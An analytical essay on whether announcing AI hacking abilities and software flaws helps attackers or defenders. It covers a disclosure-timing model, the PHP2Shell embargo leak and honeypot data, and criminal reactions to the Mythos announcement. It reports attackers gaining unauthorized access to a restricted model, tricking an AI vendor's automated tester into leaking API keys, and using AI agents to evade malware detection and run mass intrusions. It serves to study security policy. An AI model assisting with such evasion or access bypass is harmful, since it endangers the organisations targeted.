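The more specific an announcement is, the more it shortens attackers' search for flaws. The news that AI can find flaws in browsers barely narrows the search, since attackers were already interested in browsers. Naming the file that contains a flaw rules out nearly everything else, and in the HoF-Bench experiment that sort of hint was enough for a cheap model to find most of the flaws again. A vague announcement could still lead attackers to try AI tools sooner, without changing their targets.

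Defenders have limited attention too. The person who installs patches at a local council has many other jobs, and a frightening headline may prompt them to install the patches this week. Professional attackers presumably follow the subject more closely than most of their victims do, so the victims may learn more from publicity. Bostrom wrote that he was not trying to settle how common or serious the harms were, or how they compared with benefits like these, so his catalogue of harms is not by itself an argument for silence.

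### Who can use the knowledge, and can anyone fix the problem?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, 2020) applies this kind of reasoning to AI research. To assess how much publication helps attackers, it considers whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. These factors work against each other, because a skilled state team can use almost anything but would probably have worked the result out for itself, while a novice would never have worked it out but can't do much with a technical paper.

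Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to apply a result but not skilled enough to have found it themselves. AI tools probably extend this benefit to less skilled attackers, because someone who can't write an exploit from a published description may be able to give the description to a model that can.

The benefit to defenders also depends on what they already know and can use, and Shevlane and Dafoe add three more factors: how many extra people will work on a solution once they hear of the problem, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it. All three favour defenders when the problem is a software flaw. The maker can usually write a patch and deliver it over the internet, which is a large part of why disclosing flaws often helps defenders more than attackers.

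Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had borrowed that conclusion from computer security without checking whether the same conditions held for AI. Much misuse of AI exploits people and institutions, which are hard to patch. If a model can write convincing lies, no software update can make readers better at spotting them.

Their doubt applies less to cyber abilities than to most other AI research. The flaws that Mythos Preview found were ordinary errors in ordinary code, and routine patches fixed the ones that Anthropic described. But the doubt applies in full when a model writes persuasive emails that trick staff into giving away their passwords. It also applies to some extent to equipment that is difficult to update, such as a factory controller for which a patch may exist but can't be installed without halting production. The same announcement could therefore help people whose browsers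 update overnight but harm the factory.

### An example with numbers

None of these frameworks gives the size of the improvement in defence needed to make up for a given benefit to attackers. Swire's comes closest, but as Adam Shostack's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) pointed out, it rates its factors as high or low, without numbers. A small calculation can fill this gap, using figures chosen for illustration rather than measured.

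In a simple model of one flaw present in many systems, attackers who can't yet use the flaw gain the ability at a rate of r per day, and people patch the remaining systems at a rate of λ per day. A rate of 0.01 means roughly a 1% chance each day, or an average wait of 100 days. A system is exposed from the day attackers can use the flaw until it is patched. If the patch comes first, the system is never exposed.

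The chance that attackers have the ability by day t is 1 − e^(−rt), and the chance that a system is still unpatched on that day is e^(−λt). If the two are independent, the chance that the system is exposed on day t is one multiplied by the other. Adding this up over all days gives the expected number of exposed days:

∫₀^∞ (1 − e^(−rt)) e^(−λt) dt = 1/λ − 1/(λ + r) = r / (λ(λ + r))

The average time that attackers can exploit the flaw before it is patched is the chance that they develop an attack before the patch arrives, r/(λ + r), multiplied by the average further wait for the patch when they do, 1/λ.

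| | r | λ | Chance attackers get there first | Expected exposed days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | 50 |
| Flaw published, fast patching | 0.5 | 0.05 | 91% | 18 |
| Flaw published, slow patching | 0.5 | 0.015 | 97% | 65 |
| Vague announcement, small response | 0.02 | 0.012 | 63% | 52 |
| Vague announcement, larger response | 0.02 | 0.015 | 57% | 38 |

Whether publishing the flaw helps or harms depends on how much defenders speed up. In this example, publication makes attackers fifty times faster, but exposure still falls by almost two-thirds if patching becomes five times faster. If patching becomes only one and a half times faster, exposure rises by nearly a third.

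Patching time limits the harm that faster attackers can do. Even if every attacker could use the flaw immediately, a system would be exposed only until it was patched. Silence leaves a system exposed for 50 days in this example, so any disclosure that cut the average patching time from 100 days to less than 50 would be worthwhile, however much it taught attackers. A vague announcement would be worthwhile if the average fell below about 81 days, but it gives each vendor less reason to patch quickly, as the comparison with named flaws suggested.

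The effect can differ between organisations that read the same news. Suppose someone publishes the flaw, and half the affected systems are patched quickly and half slowly. Publication then shortens average exposure to 41 days, but lengthens it by 15 days for the slowly patched systems.

Silence also leaves defenders more exposed as AI improves. If attackers with AI would find the flaw at a rate of 0.05 without publicity, silence leads to 83 exposed days instead of 50. Publishing then favours defenders once the average patching time falls from 100 days to about 85, whereas with the original figures it had to fall to about 52. This supports the earlier argument that rediscovery strengthens the case for publishing, provided that defenders respond at all.

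The formula treats both rates as constant and independent, and neither assumption is quite true. Nobody can install a patch before the maker has written it, and attackers can learn about the flaw by studying the patch. The calculation also counts days of exposure rather than attacks, so it leaves out deterrence. Swire observed that attackers can see a high wall from far away and decide not to attack, and news that defenders have powerful AI might deter some attackers in the same way.

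An administrator who hears about a flaw can also protect a machine without a patch by switching off the affected feature, blocking certain traffic or watching the machine more closely, sometimes within hours. The formula leaves this out, which makes publication look worse than it is, at least when the announcement is specific enough to act on. The formula also counts a day of exposure at a hospital the same as a day on a forgotten test server, and this could matter more. If the slow half in the earlier example were mostly hospitals, publication could increase the total harm even though the average improved.

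The formula also assumes that nobody can use the flaw at the start. If attackers already can, a system is exposed until it gets the patch, which takes 100 days on average under silence and 67 with publication and slow patching. If there is an even chance that they already can, the expected exposure is 75 days under silence and 66 with publication, so publishing the flaw reduces expected exposure even though patching is slow.

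## Can news that a flaw exists set off attacks before the details are out?

On 8 July 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky announced a serious flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which translates the name of a website into the numerical address of the machine that hosts it. An attacker could use the flaw to send a website's visitors to a fake site. Microsoft, Cisco and other makers of DNS software released patches together that day, but Kaminsky kept the details to himself. He planned to present them at a conference in August and asked other researchers not to speculate in public before then, to give administrators time to install the patches.

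The details stayed secret for thirteen days. On 21 July another researcher, Halvar Flake, posted a nearly correct guess, and a security firm that already knew them then published them by mistake. Working attack code appeared two days later. Kaminsky replied with a blog post titled "13>0", meaning that thirteen days of patching had been better than none.

Flake worked out the DNS flaw without a leak. He knew that the flaw was serious, and the patches made a DNS server's answers harder to forge, which was a strong clue to what the flaw allowed. Getting from those clues to the flaw took an expert in 2008, but in 2026 a reader can give similar clues to an AI model.

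### Why a hint is worth so much

Most searches for flaws find nothing, and the searcher can't tell whether they missed a flaw or there was none to find. Once news gets out that a flaw exists, searchers know there is something to find.

Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a program contains a serious flaw, and that one search would find it 30% of the time if it were there. If p is the initial belief, d the chance that a search succeeds when there is something to find, and k the number of failed searches so far, the belief after those failures is

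p(1 − d)^k / (p(1 − d)^k + 1 − p)

After five failed searches, the belief that a flaw exists has dropped from 50% to 14%. A sixth search then has about a 4% chance of finding anything, so it makes sense to try another program. Someone who has heard that the flaw exists starts with p = 1 and stays there, so their sixth search still has a 30% chance of finding it.

The figures are invented, and the formula treats every search as independent. The rediscovery experiments suggested that a model that has missed a flaw once will often miss it again, though switching to a different model partly reduces this problem.

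News that a flaw exists usually names the affected program too. When that program is an obvious target, such as the software behind most websites, attackers learn little from its name and benefit mainly from knowing that searching will turn up a flaw.

AI makes each search easier. In an article for the training company PentesterLab (2026), its founder Louis Nyffenegger argued that a patch used to give defenders some time, because somebody had to find the relevant change, understand it and build an exploit, and few people had the patience. Maintainers sometimes made this harder by hiding a security fix among unrelated changes, such as renamed variables. For years, Linux kernel developers fixed security flaws without labelling them as security fixes. Nyffenegger doubts that hiding a fix among other changes still works, because a model can keep reading code long after a person would lose patience.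 He suggested misleading attackers instead, for example by releasing a security fix as a routine clean-up.

That might fool some attackers for a while. But administrators use the same labels to decide which updates are urgent, so a fix labeled as unimportant will look unimportant to them too.

### Two cases from July 2026

Nyffenegger was writing about two flaws from the previous few days. The first was in Fastjson, a Java library for reading and writing data. Its finders mentioned it in public before they released the technical details. Other people began investigating, and working exploits appeared before the full write-up. This is the closest recent parallel to the DNS case, but Nyffenegger gave no dates, and some of those people may already have been examining Fastjson. The existence of working exploits also doesn't show that anyone used them in an attack.

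The second flaw, nicknamed wp2shell, was in WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites. Patchstack, a company that protects WordPress sites, saw the first attempts to exploit it about 90 minutes after the fixed version came out. The developers had put the fix in their public code repository about 90 minutes before that release, so anyone watching the repository could have seen it about three hours before the first attempts. WordPress sites usually install such fixes automatically, but they normally check for them only about twice a day, so many properly maintained sites were still unpatched when the attempts began.

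Outsiders also worked out this flaw before its finders published their research, but they had the patch to work from, so wp2shell is mainly evidence about what people can learn by comparing patched and unpatched code. The honeypot study from 2006 had already found that patches for secret flaws set off a burst of attacks, and the difference now seems to be that this happens faster.

### PHP2Shell

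By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

A developer noticed the underlying problem in 2024 while fixing something else, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security team suspected that an attacker might be able to use it, but nobody found a way. Every fix the team considered had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing software, and the team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on one. The foundation, a nonprofit that employs several PHP developers, called the delay "a structural failure".

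AI-assisted audits solved a problem in PHP that had defeated human experts in 2024. The security firm Calif began examining PHP on 30 July 2026, under an OpenAI programme for open-source software, and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, and another firm, Wiz, reported a further way to reach it on 24 August. At least three groups had therefore found the problem within a fortnight. Calif and OpenAI were working in the same programme, so it isn't surprising that they were searching the same code in the same weeks, but the overlap still fits the view that AI tools make rediscovery more common.

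The repair took ten weeks and touched 390 files, according to Daubois (2026) in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*. PHP's developers ship only source code, so the fix also had to go through the Linux distributions and hosting companies that package PHP for everyone else. Close to 100 vendors were under an embargo, an agreement to say nothing until a set time, in this case Thursday 22 October.

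A secret shared by so many people is hard to keep. If each of 100 organisations has a 1% chance of leaking it before the date, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

### One tip and one night

The best evidence about the effect of news without details comes from before the public leak. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) summarises an account by Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-built versions of open-source software. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard found the same issue independently, using its own tools and a leading AI model that it gave a basic prompt to look for serious flaws in PHP. The next day, it received the full details and confirmed that some of its findings matched.

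Lorenc was defending a decision that others were criticizing, and his defence was stronger if the discovery was easy. Chainguard also specializes in software security, so an average criminal might not have made the same discovery. But Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member who disputed other parts of the account, did not dispute this part in the reply that Barnes described.

The tip's contribution is harder to judge. Chainguard could presumably have used the same model to examine PHP on any other night and found the same thing, but the tip gave it a reason to look then. Similar news gives attackers the same reason to look.

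### How word got out

The public leak began at about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday 20 October, when the two CVE numbers started circulating online. One source was a user of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, who wanted to warn people who update PHP monthly. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user apologized and wrote that they had not known of any embargo.

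By that evening, attackers had much more than the news that the flaws existed. A screenshot of an attack tool had leaked. Calif had mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. The security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. The PHP Foundation said the video had "accelerated development" of exploits (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

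Daubois, who works with the PHP security team, judged that the rumours were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of the details. The most commonly recommended protective setting helped with only one of the two flaws. The first stopgap in the official advice for the other flaw appeared in none of the write-ups Daubois read. Defenders who acted on the rumours were therefore right to act urgently but could easily have left themselves exposed.

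The news seems to have misled would-be attackers too. Barnes (2026) reports in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that Dusch, a security engineer at the foundation, checked several of the exploits people were showing off and found that they worked only against a modified copy of PHP. Barnes adds that the PHP team had been using the weeks of secrecy to work with firewall companies such as Cloudflare, so that they could ship blocking rules before release day and protect sites that were slow to patch.

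The team moved the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Chainguard published fixed builds at 07:41, more than six hours early, and from then on anyone could compare them with the old ones. Lorenc said Chainguard did this because the flaw had been easy to find, a lot was already public, and other security firms had confirmed attacks. Adermann replied that those firms had seen only people "probing, trying to exploit". Much of the quarrel was about whether a failed attempt counts as exploitation, and the news coverage over the following days was unclear on the same point.

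### What the decoys recorded

Nearly everything known about when the first attacks began comes from honeypots, which are decoy servers. A decoy has no real users, so any request it receives is suspicious. If the request resembles a particular exploit, its timestamp shows that somebody had the exploit, or a guess at it, by then. The timestamp doesn't show who sent the request or why, and both security researchers and criminals send such requests.

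Simple decoys only imitate a server, so they can't show whether an attack would have worked. A decoy that runs the flawed software can, but only for the configuration its owner chose. Neither kind detects an attack aimed at one chosen victim. A small number of decoys can also miss a fairly large campaign. If attackers try one server in every hundred, at random, there is only a 12% chance that any of thirteen decoys will receive a request.

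The security company OffSeq (*PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026), the monitoring company GreyNoise (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026) and Amazon each published times for PHP2Shell.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | One attempt on a decoy run by Amazon |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers begin to circulate |
| 20 October, 21:57 | Earliest request in the group that OffSeq links to PHP2Shell with lower confidence |
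| 21 October, 02:00 to 08:00 | Varied attempts on decoys run by Amazon |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes fixed builds |
| 21 October, 08:36 | Earliest related activity recorded by GreyNoise |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes |
| 21 October, 16:21 | First request containing the distinctive field tracked by OffSeq |

The attempt on 17 October came three days before the CVE numbers circulated, so the public leak did not cause it. Amazon thought the sender was probably an attacker, because the request came through a commercial anonymising network while the flaw was still under embargo, but it could not tell how the sender had learned of it. People at several companies already knew about PHP2Shell by then, and Chainguard had received its tip the day before. The flaw may have leaked privately, an attacker may have found it independently, or a researcher may have been discreetly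 testing an exploit.

One attempt is also weak evidence for some of the headlines. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the fixes came out, though the title doesn't suggest this.

OffSeq announced that its decoys received the first request resembling an exploit about sixteen hours before the patch, which would be seven hours after the leak. That finding depends on four addresses that sent unusually large requests. These requests fit one of the documented ways of triggering the flaw, but they lacked the field that made later ones easy to recognise, and OffSeq was less confident that they were linked to the flaw.

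The field is better evidence. It appeared in no requests to OffSeq's decoys in the six weeks before 20 October, then appeared two hours and twenty-one minutes after the fixes were released. Five addresses sent it, one of which accounted for 269 requests. OffSeq said both flaws depend on the field, but Daubois tied the feature behind it to only one of them. If Daubois is right, the field's absence for six weeks is weak evidence about whether anyone tried the other flaw. The feature also kept coming up in the rumours, so some senders may have been copying them.

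The stronger evidence that the leak set off attacks comes from Amazon, which saw attempts begin in the early hours of 21 October, about eleven hours after the CVE numbers appeared and before any official patch was out. The attempts differed from one another and came through several anonymising services, which suggests more than one attacker. Nobody knows whether any would have worked on a real server. They began before Chainguard's early builds came out, so those builds can't have started the attacks. The first activity in GreyNoise's records came 55 minutes after the builds, but GreyNoise began its count only on 21 October and could not have dated anything earlier.

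### Was the alarm proportionate?

Many organisations acted before they knew whether the attacks worked. AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026) reports that government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline on 21 October. McElroy's *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (2026) reports that Britain ordered dozens of official sites offline, and that the BBC and some municipalities also rushed to protect their services. TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* lists Wikipedia and the Internet Archive among the sites affected. Greig put the total for that day in the hundreds.

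The attack numbers also sounded alarming, but they varied widely depending on who was counting. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reported millions of attempts by 22 October. A laboratory in Delft had counted just over 50,000 by the morning of 26 October, from more than 600 addresses. GreyNoise counted 209,276 by 28 October, from 414 addresses. These totals don't measure harm, and they aren't comparable because each operator has a different fleet and defines an attempt differently.

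Successful attacks were much rarer than attempts. According to *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026), dozens of experts said two days after the release that no attempt had succeeded. An exploit developer at the security firm VulnCheck described many of the circulating exploits as "garbage and nonfunctional" because they worked only in a laboratory or on servers with unusual settings. Sophos withdrew a report of a successful attack, and Palo Alto Networks withdrew its claim that PHP2Shell was behind an attack on a European government agency.

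The first confirmed successful attacks were on decoys. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, a researcher at Perplexity recorded 35 on an unpatched server that he had deliberately made easy to attack. GreyNoise recorded two, about one per 100,000 attempts. Both came from one address on 28 October, a week after the leak.

Soon afterwards, on 25 October, the security company Dream found traces of what looked like a Chinese campaign, run with AI assistance, that had taken full control of 25 servers, some of them in a network linked to the US government. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) puts the count at 24 firewalls in four countries. The attackers combined PHP2Shell with a second exploit. Decoys miss this sort of attack, so "no known victims" in the first week was weak evidence that there were none.

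The number of victims was low at first mainly because a reliable exploit was hard to build, rather than because frightened administrators patched quickly. On 22 October the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about 1 million on a fixed one. Some of the 41 million may have had a repaired copy under an old version number, and firewall rules protected others, but most of the web was probably still open to attack when the experts were finding no successful attacks.

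That might not last. VulnCheck found a way past the memory protection that was stopping most attackers, and another firm, Trail of Bits, had an unpublished exploit that its chief executive said worked against servers with ordinary settings. Marcus Hutchins of the security company Expel pointed out that someone had already built a scanner for vulnerable machines. Attackers could use it to list targets while they waited for a working exploit.

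With a fix only hours away, closing a government site for a day therefore seems reasonable if the site held sensitive data. For a site with nothing worth stealing, a temporary firewall rule would probably have been enough. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) was still asking in December whether the episode had been an emergency or hysteria. A fair judgment depends on what people could have known on 21 October, when it was clear how severe the flaw was but not how hard it was to exploit.

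The leak probably did limited damage. Without it, the attempts would have started when the fixes came out on 22 October, and the leak brought that release forward by a day. Attackers had a night to attempt exploits before the patch, though none of those attacks is known to have succeeded, and distributors who had not finished packaging the fix had to rush. The same leak could have done far more harm if the flaw had been as easy to exploit as wp2shell seems to have been.

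### Attacks that nobody announced

Keeping a flaw secret does not stop attackers who already know about it. Attackers exploited a flaw in cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies use to manage websites, for 64 days before anyone disclosed it in the spring of 2026. A field journal from rfxn records quiet probing over the last seventeen days of that period, starting on 11 April, then the maker's disclosure, then a 72-hour surge of attacks once somebody published a working exploit.

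Both sides of the disclosure argument can cite this case. For 64 days, silence protected cPanel's attackers from discovery, and customers had no reason to check their servers or restrict access to them. Publication then drew many new attackers. The surge followed the exploit code rather than the announcement alone, which fits the older finding that full disclosure makes attacks start sooner. The journal deliberately omits the number of victims, so its account doesn't show whether the two months of silence or the three-day surge did more harm.

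cPanel isn't a freak case. Amazon's decoys also caught attackers using a flaw in Citrix's remote-access equipment before its public disclosure, according to AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days*. The same group had a secret flaw in a Cisco product.

Earlier research by GreyNoise suggests that activity before a disclosure is common. In 2025 the company examined 216 spikes in scanning and attack traffic against equipment such as firewalls and remote-access gateways. In 80% of cases, a new CVE in the same maker's products followed within six weeks. Attackers may have been listing targets for a flaw they already knew about, or may have found a new flaw while trying old ones. Part of the pattern could also be coincidence, because large makers publish flaws so often that many six-week periods would contain one anyway.

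Whatever the cause, this makes it risky to compare attacks in the week before a disclosure with attacks in the week after. If scanning was already climbing, some of the later attacks would have happened without the news, so a simple comparison overstates the effect of the news. The comparison can also understate that effect if the earlier week had unusually many attacks.

A distinctive trace, such as the field that OffSeq tracked, avoids part of this problem because a count that stayed at zero for six weeks has no rising trend to account for. But analysts usually learn what to look for only after the flaw is known, so they have to search old records for it, which they couldn't do if a decoy had kept only daily totals of requests in September.

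## Do attackers change what they do after an AI announcement?

Attackers tried to exploit a flaw in PHP within hours of news about it. An announcement that an AI model is good at hacking doesn't give them a specific flaw to target, so any reaction is harder to detect. They might discuss the model, try to get access to it, or change how they attack. Discussion is the easiest of these reactions to count, but it is the weakest evidence of harm.

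### Talk on criminal forums

NordLayer, which sells security products, counted posts mentioning the main AI tools on underground forums and Telegram channels from January 2024 to May 2026. Its report, *The release of Claude Opus 4.6 correlates with a record rise*, says these posts rose by about 11% after a typical model release and fell back within a few weeks. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, posts rose by 44% from the previous month, then settled at roughly 2,500 a month. The 11% figure is hard to interpret because developers release models so often that most months follow a release.

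NordLayer reports no separate jump after the Mythos announcement, and April was one of the steady months after February. Anyone could buy Opus 4.6, but hardly anyone could use Mythos, so criminals may talk more about models they can use than about models they have only read about. The comparison is weak evidence for this, though, because NordLayer searched for "Claude AI" and four similar terms and would not have counted a post that mentioned only Mythos.

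In NordLayer's counts, posts about purpose-built criminal tools such as WormGPT grew almost as fast as posts that paired AI with phishing, yet NordLayer describes talk of the tools as stalled and phishing as the fastest-growing use. It found 155 posts about the tools in all of 2025 and 93 in the first five months of 2026, so the monthly rate rose by 44%. The monthly rate for phishing posts rose by 46%. The counts are also based on keywords, so they don't distinguish a criminal's plan from a copied headline or a joke.

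Researchers at the security company Sophos read the forum threads themselves. Their report, *AI in the underground*, says the April announcement set off discussions among established members. Some doubted the claims about Mythos, and many speculated about what AI could do for them. Elsewhere on the forums, people worried that AI would take away their paid work writing malware. So criminals certainly noticed the announcement, but Sophos didn't verify what they claimed to be doing with AI, and it warned that some may be experimenting without posting.

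A hacking tool promoted soon after an AI announcement may not be a response to it. Sophos describes four AI-related hacking tools that people promoted on forums between 5 and 12 April. The first post came two days before the announcement. The other three came within a week after it, but their sellers had presumably been working on the tools for longer than a few days.

In one thread in the Sophos collection, a forum administrator posted about an attacker who had used Claude against Mexican government networks, and other members responded by discussing and swapping stolen Claude code. That story may have been more useful to them than the Mythos story because it described an attack with a model they could get.

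### Attempts to get the model

Sources disagree about when the Discord group got into Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's original report, *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), said the group got in on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026) gives the date as 7 April. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, put it in February, on the day of the model's debut, but that can't be right because the debut was in April. Anthropic's own staff began using the model in February, which may explain the mistake.

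Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and some documents. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration. The group reportedly used the model regularly and, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, still had access two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems.

The announcement may have prompted the access, which happened the same day. But Anthropic was also extending the model to more organisations at about that time, so people who were already looking for it could have found it then without any public post.

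David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. He also said China must already have broken in. His only argument was that if a random Discord group could do it, China could too, which is plausible but isn't evidence that China did.

Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a more determined attempt. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology companies began targeting AI companies. The attacker tricked one AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over its API keys, the codes that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense, then attacked about thirty AI companies within roughly four days. The stated goal was to reach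 a pre-release Claude model. The attacker tried more than a dozen routes to it, and all failed.

This is fairly good evidence that news of an unreleased model can change what an attacker does, since an attacker must hear of a model before hunting for it. Anthropic doesn't name the model or say when the hunt took place, so it may not have been Mythos. The attacker may also have learned of the model from a leak rather than an announcement. The hunt was partly a reaction to the restricted access, because the attacker wouldn't have needed to break in to use a model on general sale.

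### Attacks with models already on sale

Anthropic's report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In every cyber case, the attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, models the public could buy. Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on their answers).

The absence of Mythos is what one would expect from a model that hardly anyone could use, so it reveals little about the effect of publicity. The cases do show how much attackers managed without it:

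- A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware, and rebuild the malware until they stopped.
- A group in the Chinese city of Changsha, including two undergraduates, ran automated searches for flaws around the clock. One of these searches, in network equipment, produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.
- A lone French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 organisations connected with European politics, using stolen API keys.

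The Changsha group's method resembles the one in Anthropic's April post. Parallel copies of the model examined separate components, had to give evidence for what they found, and tested exploits in a laboratory. The group could have copied this method from the post. But Anthropic doesn't say when the group began using it, and the security firm AISLE had been running a broadly similar system since mid-2025, so the group could also have developed it independently.

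Anthropic says the way of working it made public in its November 2025 espionage report has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Some of these attackers may have read the report, but Anthropic points to a more ordinary route, free attack software such as PentAGI, which does much of the same work for anyone who downloads it. Several of the operations it investigated used this kind of software.

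The trade in stolen access to AI models also suggests that availability matters more than publicity. Criminals steal API keys, resell them through brokers, and run attacks on them until someone notices. One group sold fake Claude access and used it to steal its customers' accounts. This market exists only if plenty of criminals already want the models and can't easily or safely get them. More publicity would add to demand that was already partly unmet.

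The report can't show whether attacks increased after April, because Anthropic selected its most notable cases, sees only what people do with its own models, and gives no monthly totals.

The print-software campaign described in GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* did not require any of Anthropic's models. On 31 August 2026, an attacker who probably spoke Russian began building exploits for two flaws in PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printing. The attacker used OpenAI's Codex, a program that lets a model carry out coding tasks, but connected it to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For much of the rest of the campaign, the attacker used publicly available hacking tools.

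The attacker practised on a copy of the software and went from an empty workspace to the first real victim in just under four hours. Once the full campaign started, hundreds of AI agents broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. They compromised 440 installations across 48 countries, and nearly half of those installations were in education. They took full control of the wider network at only 12 organisations, though in many other cases the attacker hadn't followed up. The agents also hit some of the 28 countries that the attacker had listed to avoid.

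This campaign is hard to trace to publicity. OpenAI declared its Astra model Critical on 1 September, a day too late to have prompted it. The company's warning on 7 August came early enough that it could have. But GreyNoise had been tracking the same address since early July for attacks on other companies' equipment, and the list of countries to avoid came from previous campaigns. The attacker was experienced and used tools that were easy to get. An earlier announcement might still have given them the idea of using AI, but nothing on a decoy server would reveal that.

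The tools also improved sharply over the same months. The security firm XBOW found that cheaper models could largely complete moderately complex tasks they had failed at six months earlier (Johnson, 2026, *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*). Users can also run these models repeatedly because they cost so little. AI-assisted attacks would probably have increased during 2026 even if no developer had publicized its models' hacking abilities.

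### Did attackers need Mythos?

If cheap models could already do what Mythos did, many attackers in April lacked only the idea of using them that way, and a public demonstration could have mattered a great deal. Otherwise, the publicity was less useful to attackers without access to Mythos.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, the founder of AISLE, argued that much of the ability was already widely available. Fort gave eight small or cheap models the function containing the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicized. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model explained it fully and another partly.

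One objection to AISLE's test is obvious: it told the models too much. They received the relevant function instead of a whole operating system, and the OpenBSD prompt asked them to consider what happens when sequence numbers wrap around, which is a large part of the answer. A former penetration tester's essay, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, contrasts this with a test by Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools. For *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep's researchers gave five models eight attempts each and simply asked them to find the vulnerability in a file. None correctly identified either flaw, according to the essay, and they still mostly failed when Semgrep pointed out the function.

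Fort had acknowledged these limits and called the results an upper bound on what the models could do on their own. He replied that a well-designed search system would narrow the code down in the same way before giving it to a model. AISLE sells such a system, so it has an interest in this being true, but the argument has some support. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Claude Opus 4.6 found both flaws and GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD one. Semgrep had tested both models without success, so the instructions and tools around a model seem to matter a lot.

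False alarms are the more serious problem for an attacker with a small model. When a reader challenged the result, Fort ran seven of the models on the patched FreeBSD function, and in 13 of 19 runs (68%) they reported a flaw that was no longer there. If one function in 1,000 had a serious flaw, and a model flagged every flawed function along with 68% of the sound ones, only about one flag in 700 would be real.

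Ordinary code would probably cause fewer false alarms than a recently patched function, and one of the small models made no mistakes in three runs. But Fort didn't have the models build working exploits, which was where Mythos had improved most.

A skilled team can search for flaws with models other than Mythos. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counted three catalogued FreeBSD flaws found by AISLE and three by Anthropic in the same release cycle. So the Mythos announcement was probably most useful to attackers who could build such a search system but hadn't thought it worth the effort. People with less skill couldn't do much with the news until they had the model or a finished tool.

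### Scanning around 7 April

No published study appears to isolate a rise in scanning or attacks caused by an AI announcement, though some of the data needed for one exists. GreyNoise's weekly brief *At The Edge Clear* (2026) reports how many connections the company's decoys receive from across the internet.

| Week in 2026 | Sessions (millions) | Change from previous week |
|---|---|---|
| 2–9 March | 279.5 | |
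| 9–16 March | 301.8 | +8% |
| 16–23 March | 200.9 | −33% |
| 23–30 March | 188 | −6% |
| 30 March–6 April | 292.6 | +56% |
| 6–13 April | about 210 | −28% |

Traffic fell in the week of the Mythos announcement, which rules out a very large surge in overall scanning. But weekly traffic varies so much that a moderate reaction could easily have gone unnoticed. The five earlier weeks averaged about 253 million sessions, with a standard deviation of 54 million. By the usual rule of thumb of two standard deviations, a surge would have stood out only if the week had reached about 360 million sessions, 43% above average.

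A few operators can also change the total number of sessions by themselves. In the last week of March, GreyNoise saw daily sessions quadruple between Tuesday and Thursday as at least four scanning operations started using new machines.

Narrower counts can suggest a reaction where there may be none. Probes for Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computer, rose by 94% in the announcement week, but GreyNoise had recorded a 584% rise the week before and a steep increase in early March. On a decoy run by Bruneau (2026, *Scanning for AI Models*), probes for the passwords and keys of AI services began on 10 March and peaked on 3 April, all from one address. People were already looking for computers and accounts on which to run AI before Anthropic announced anything about Mythos.

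GreyNoise attributed 8.7 million sessions to a group of four scanning addresses, one of which first appeared on 7 April itself. GreyNoise did not suggest any link to Mythos. New addresses appear all the time, so some will first appear on any given date.

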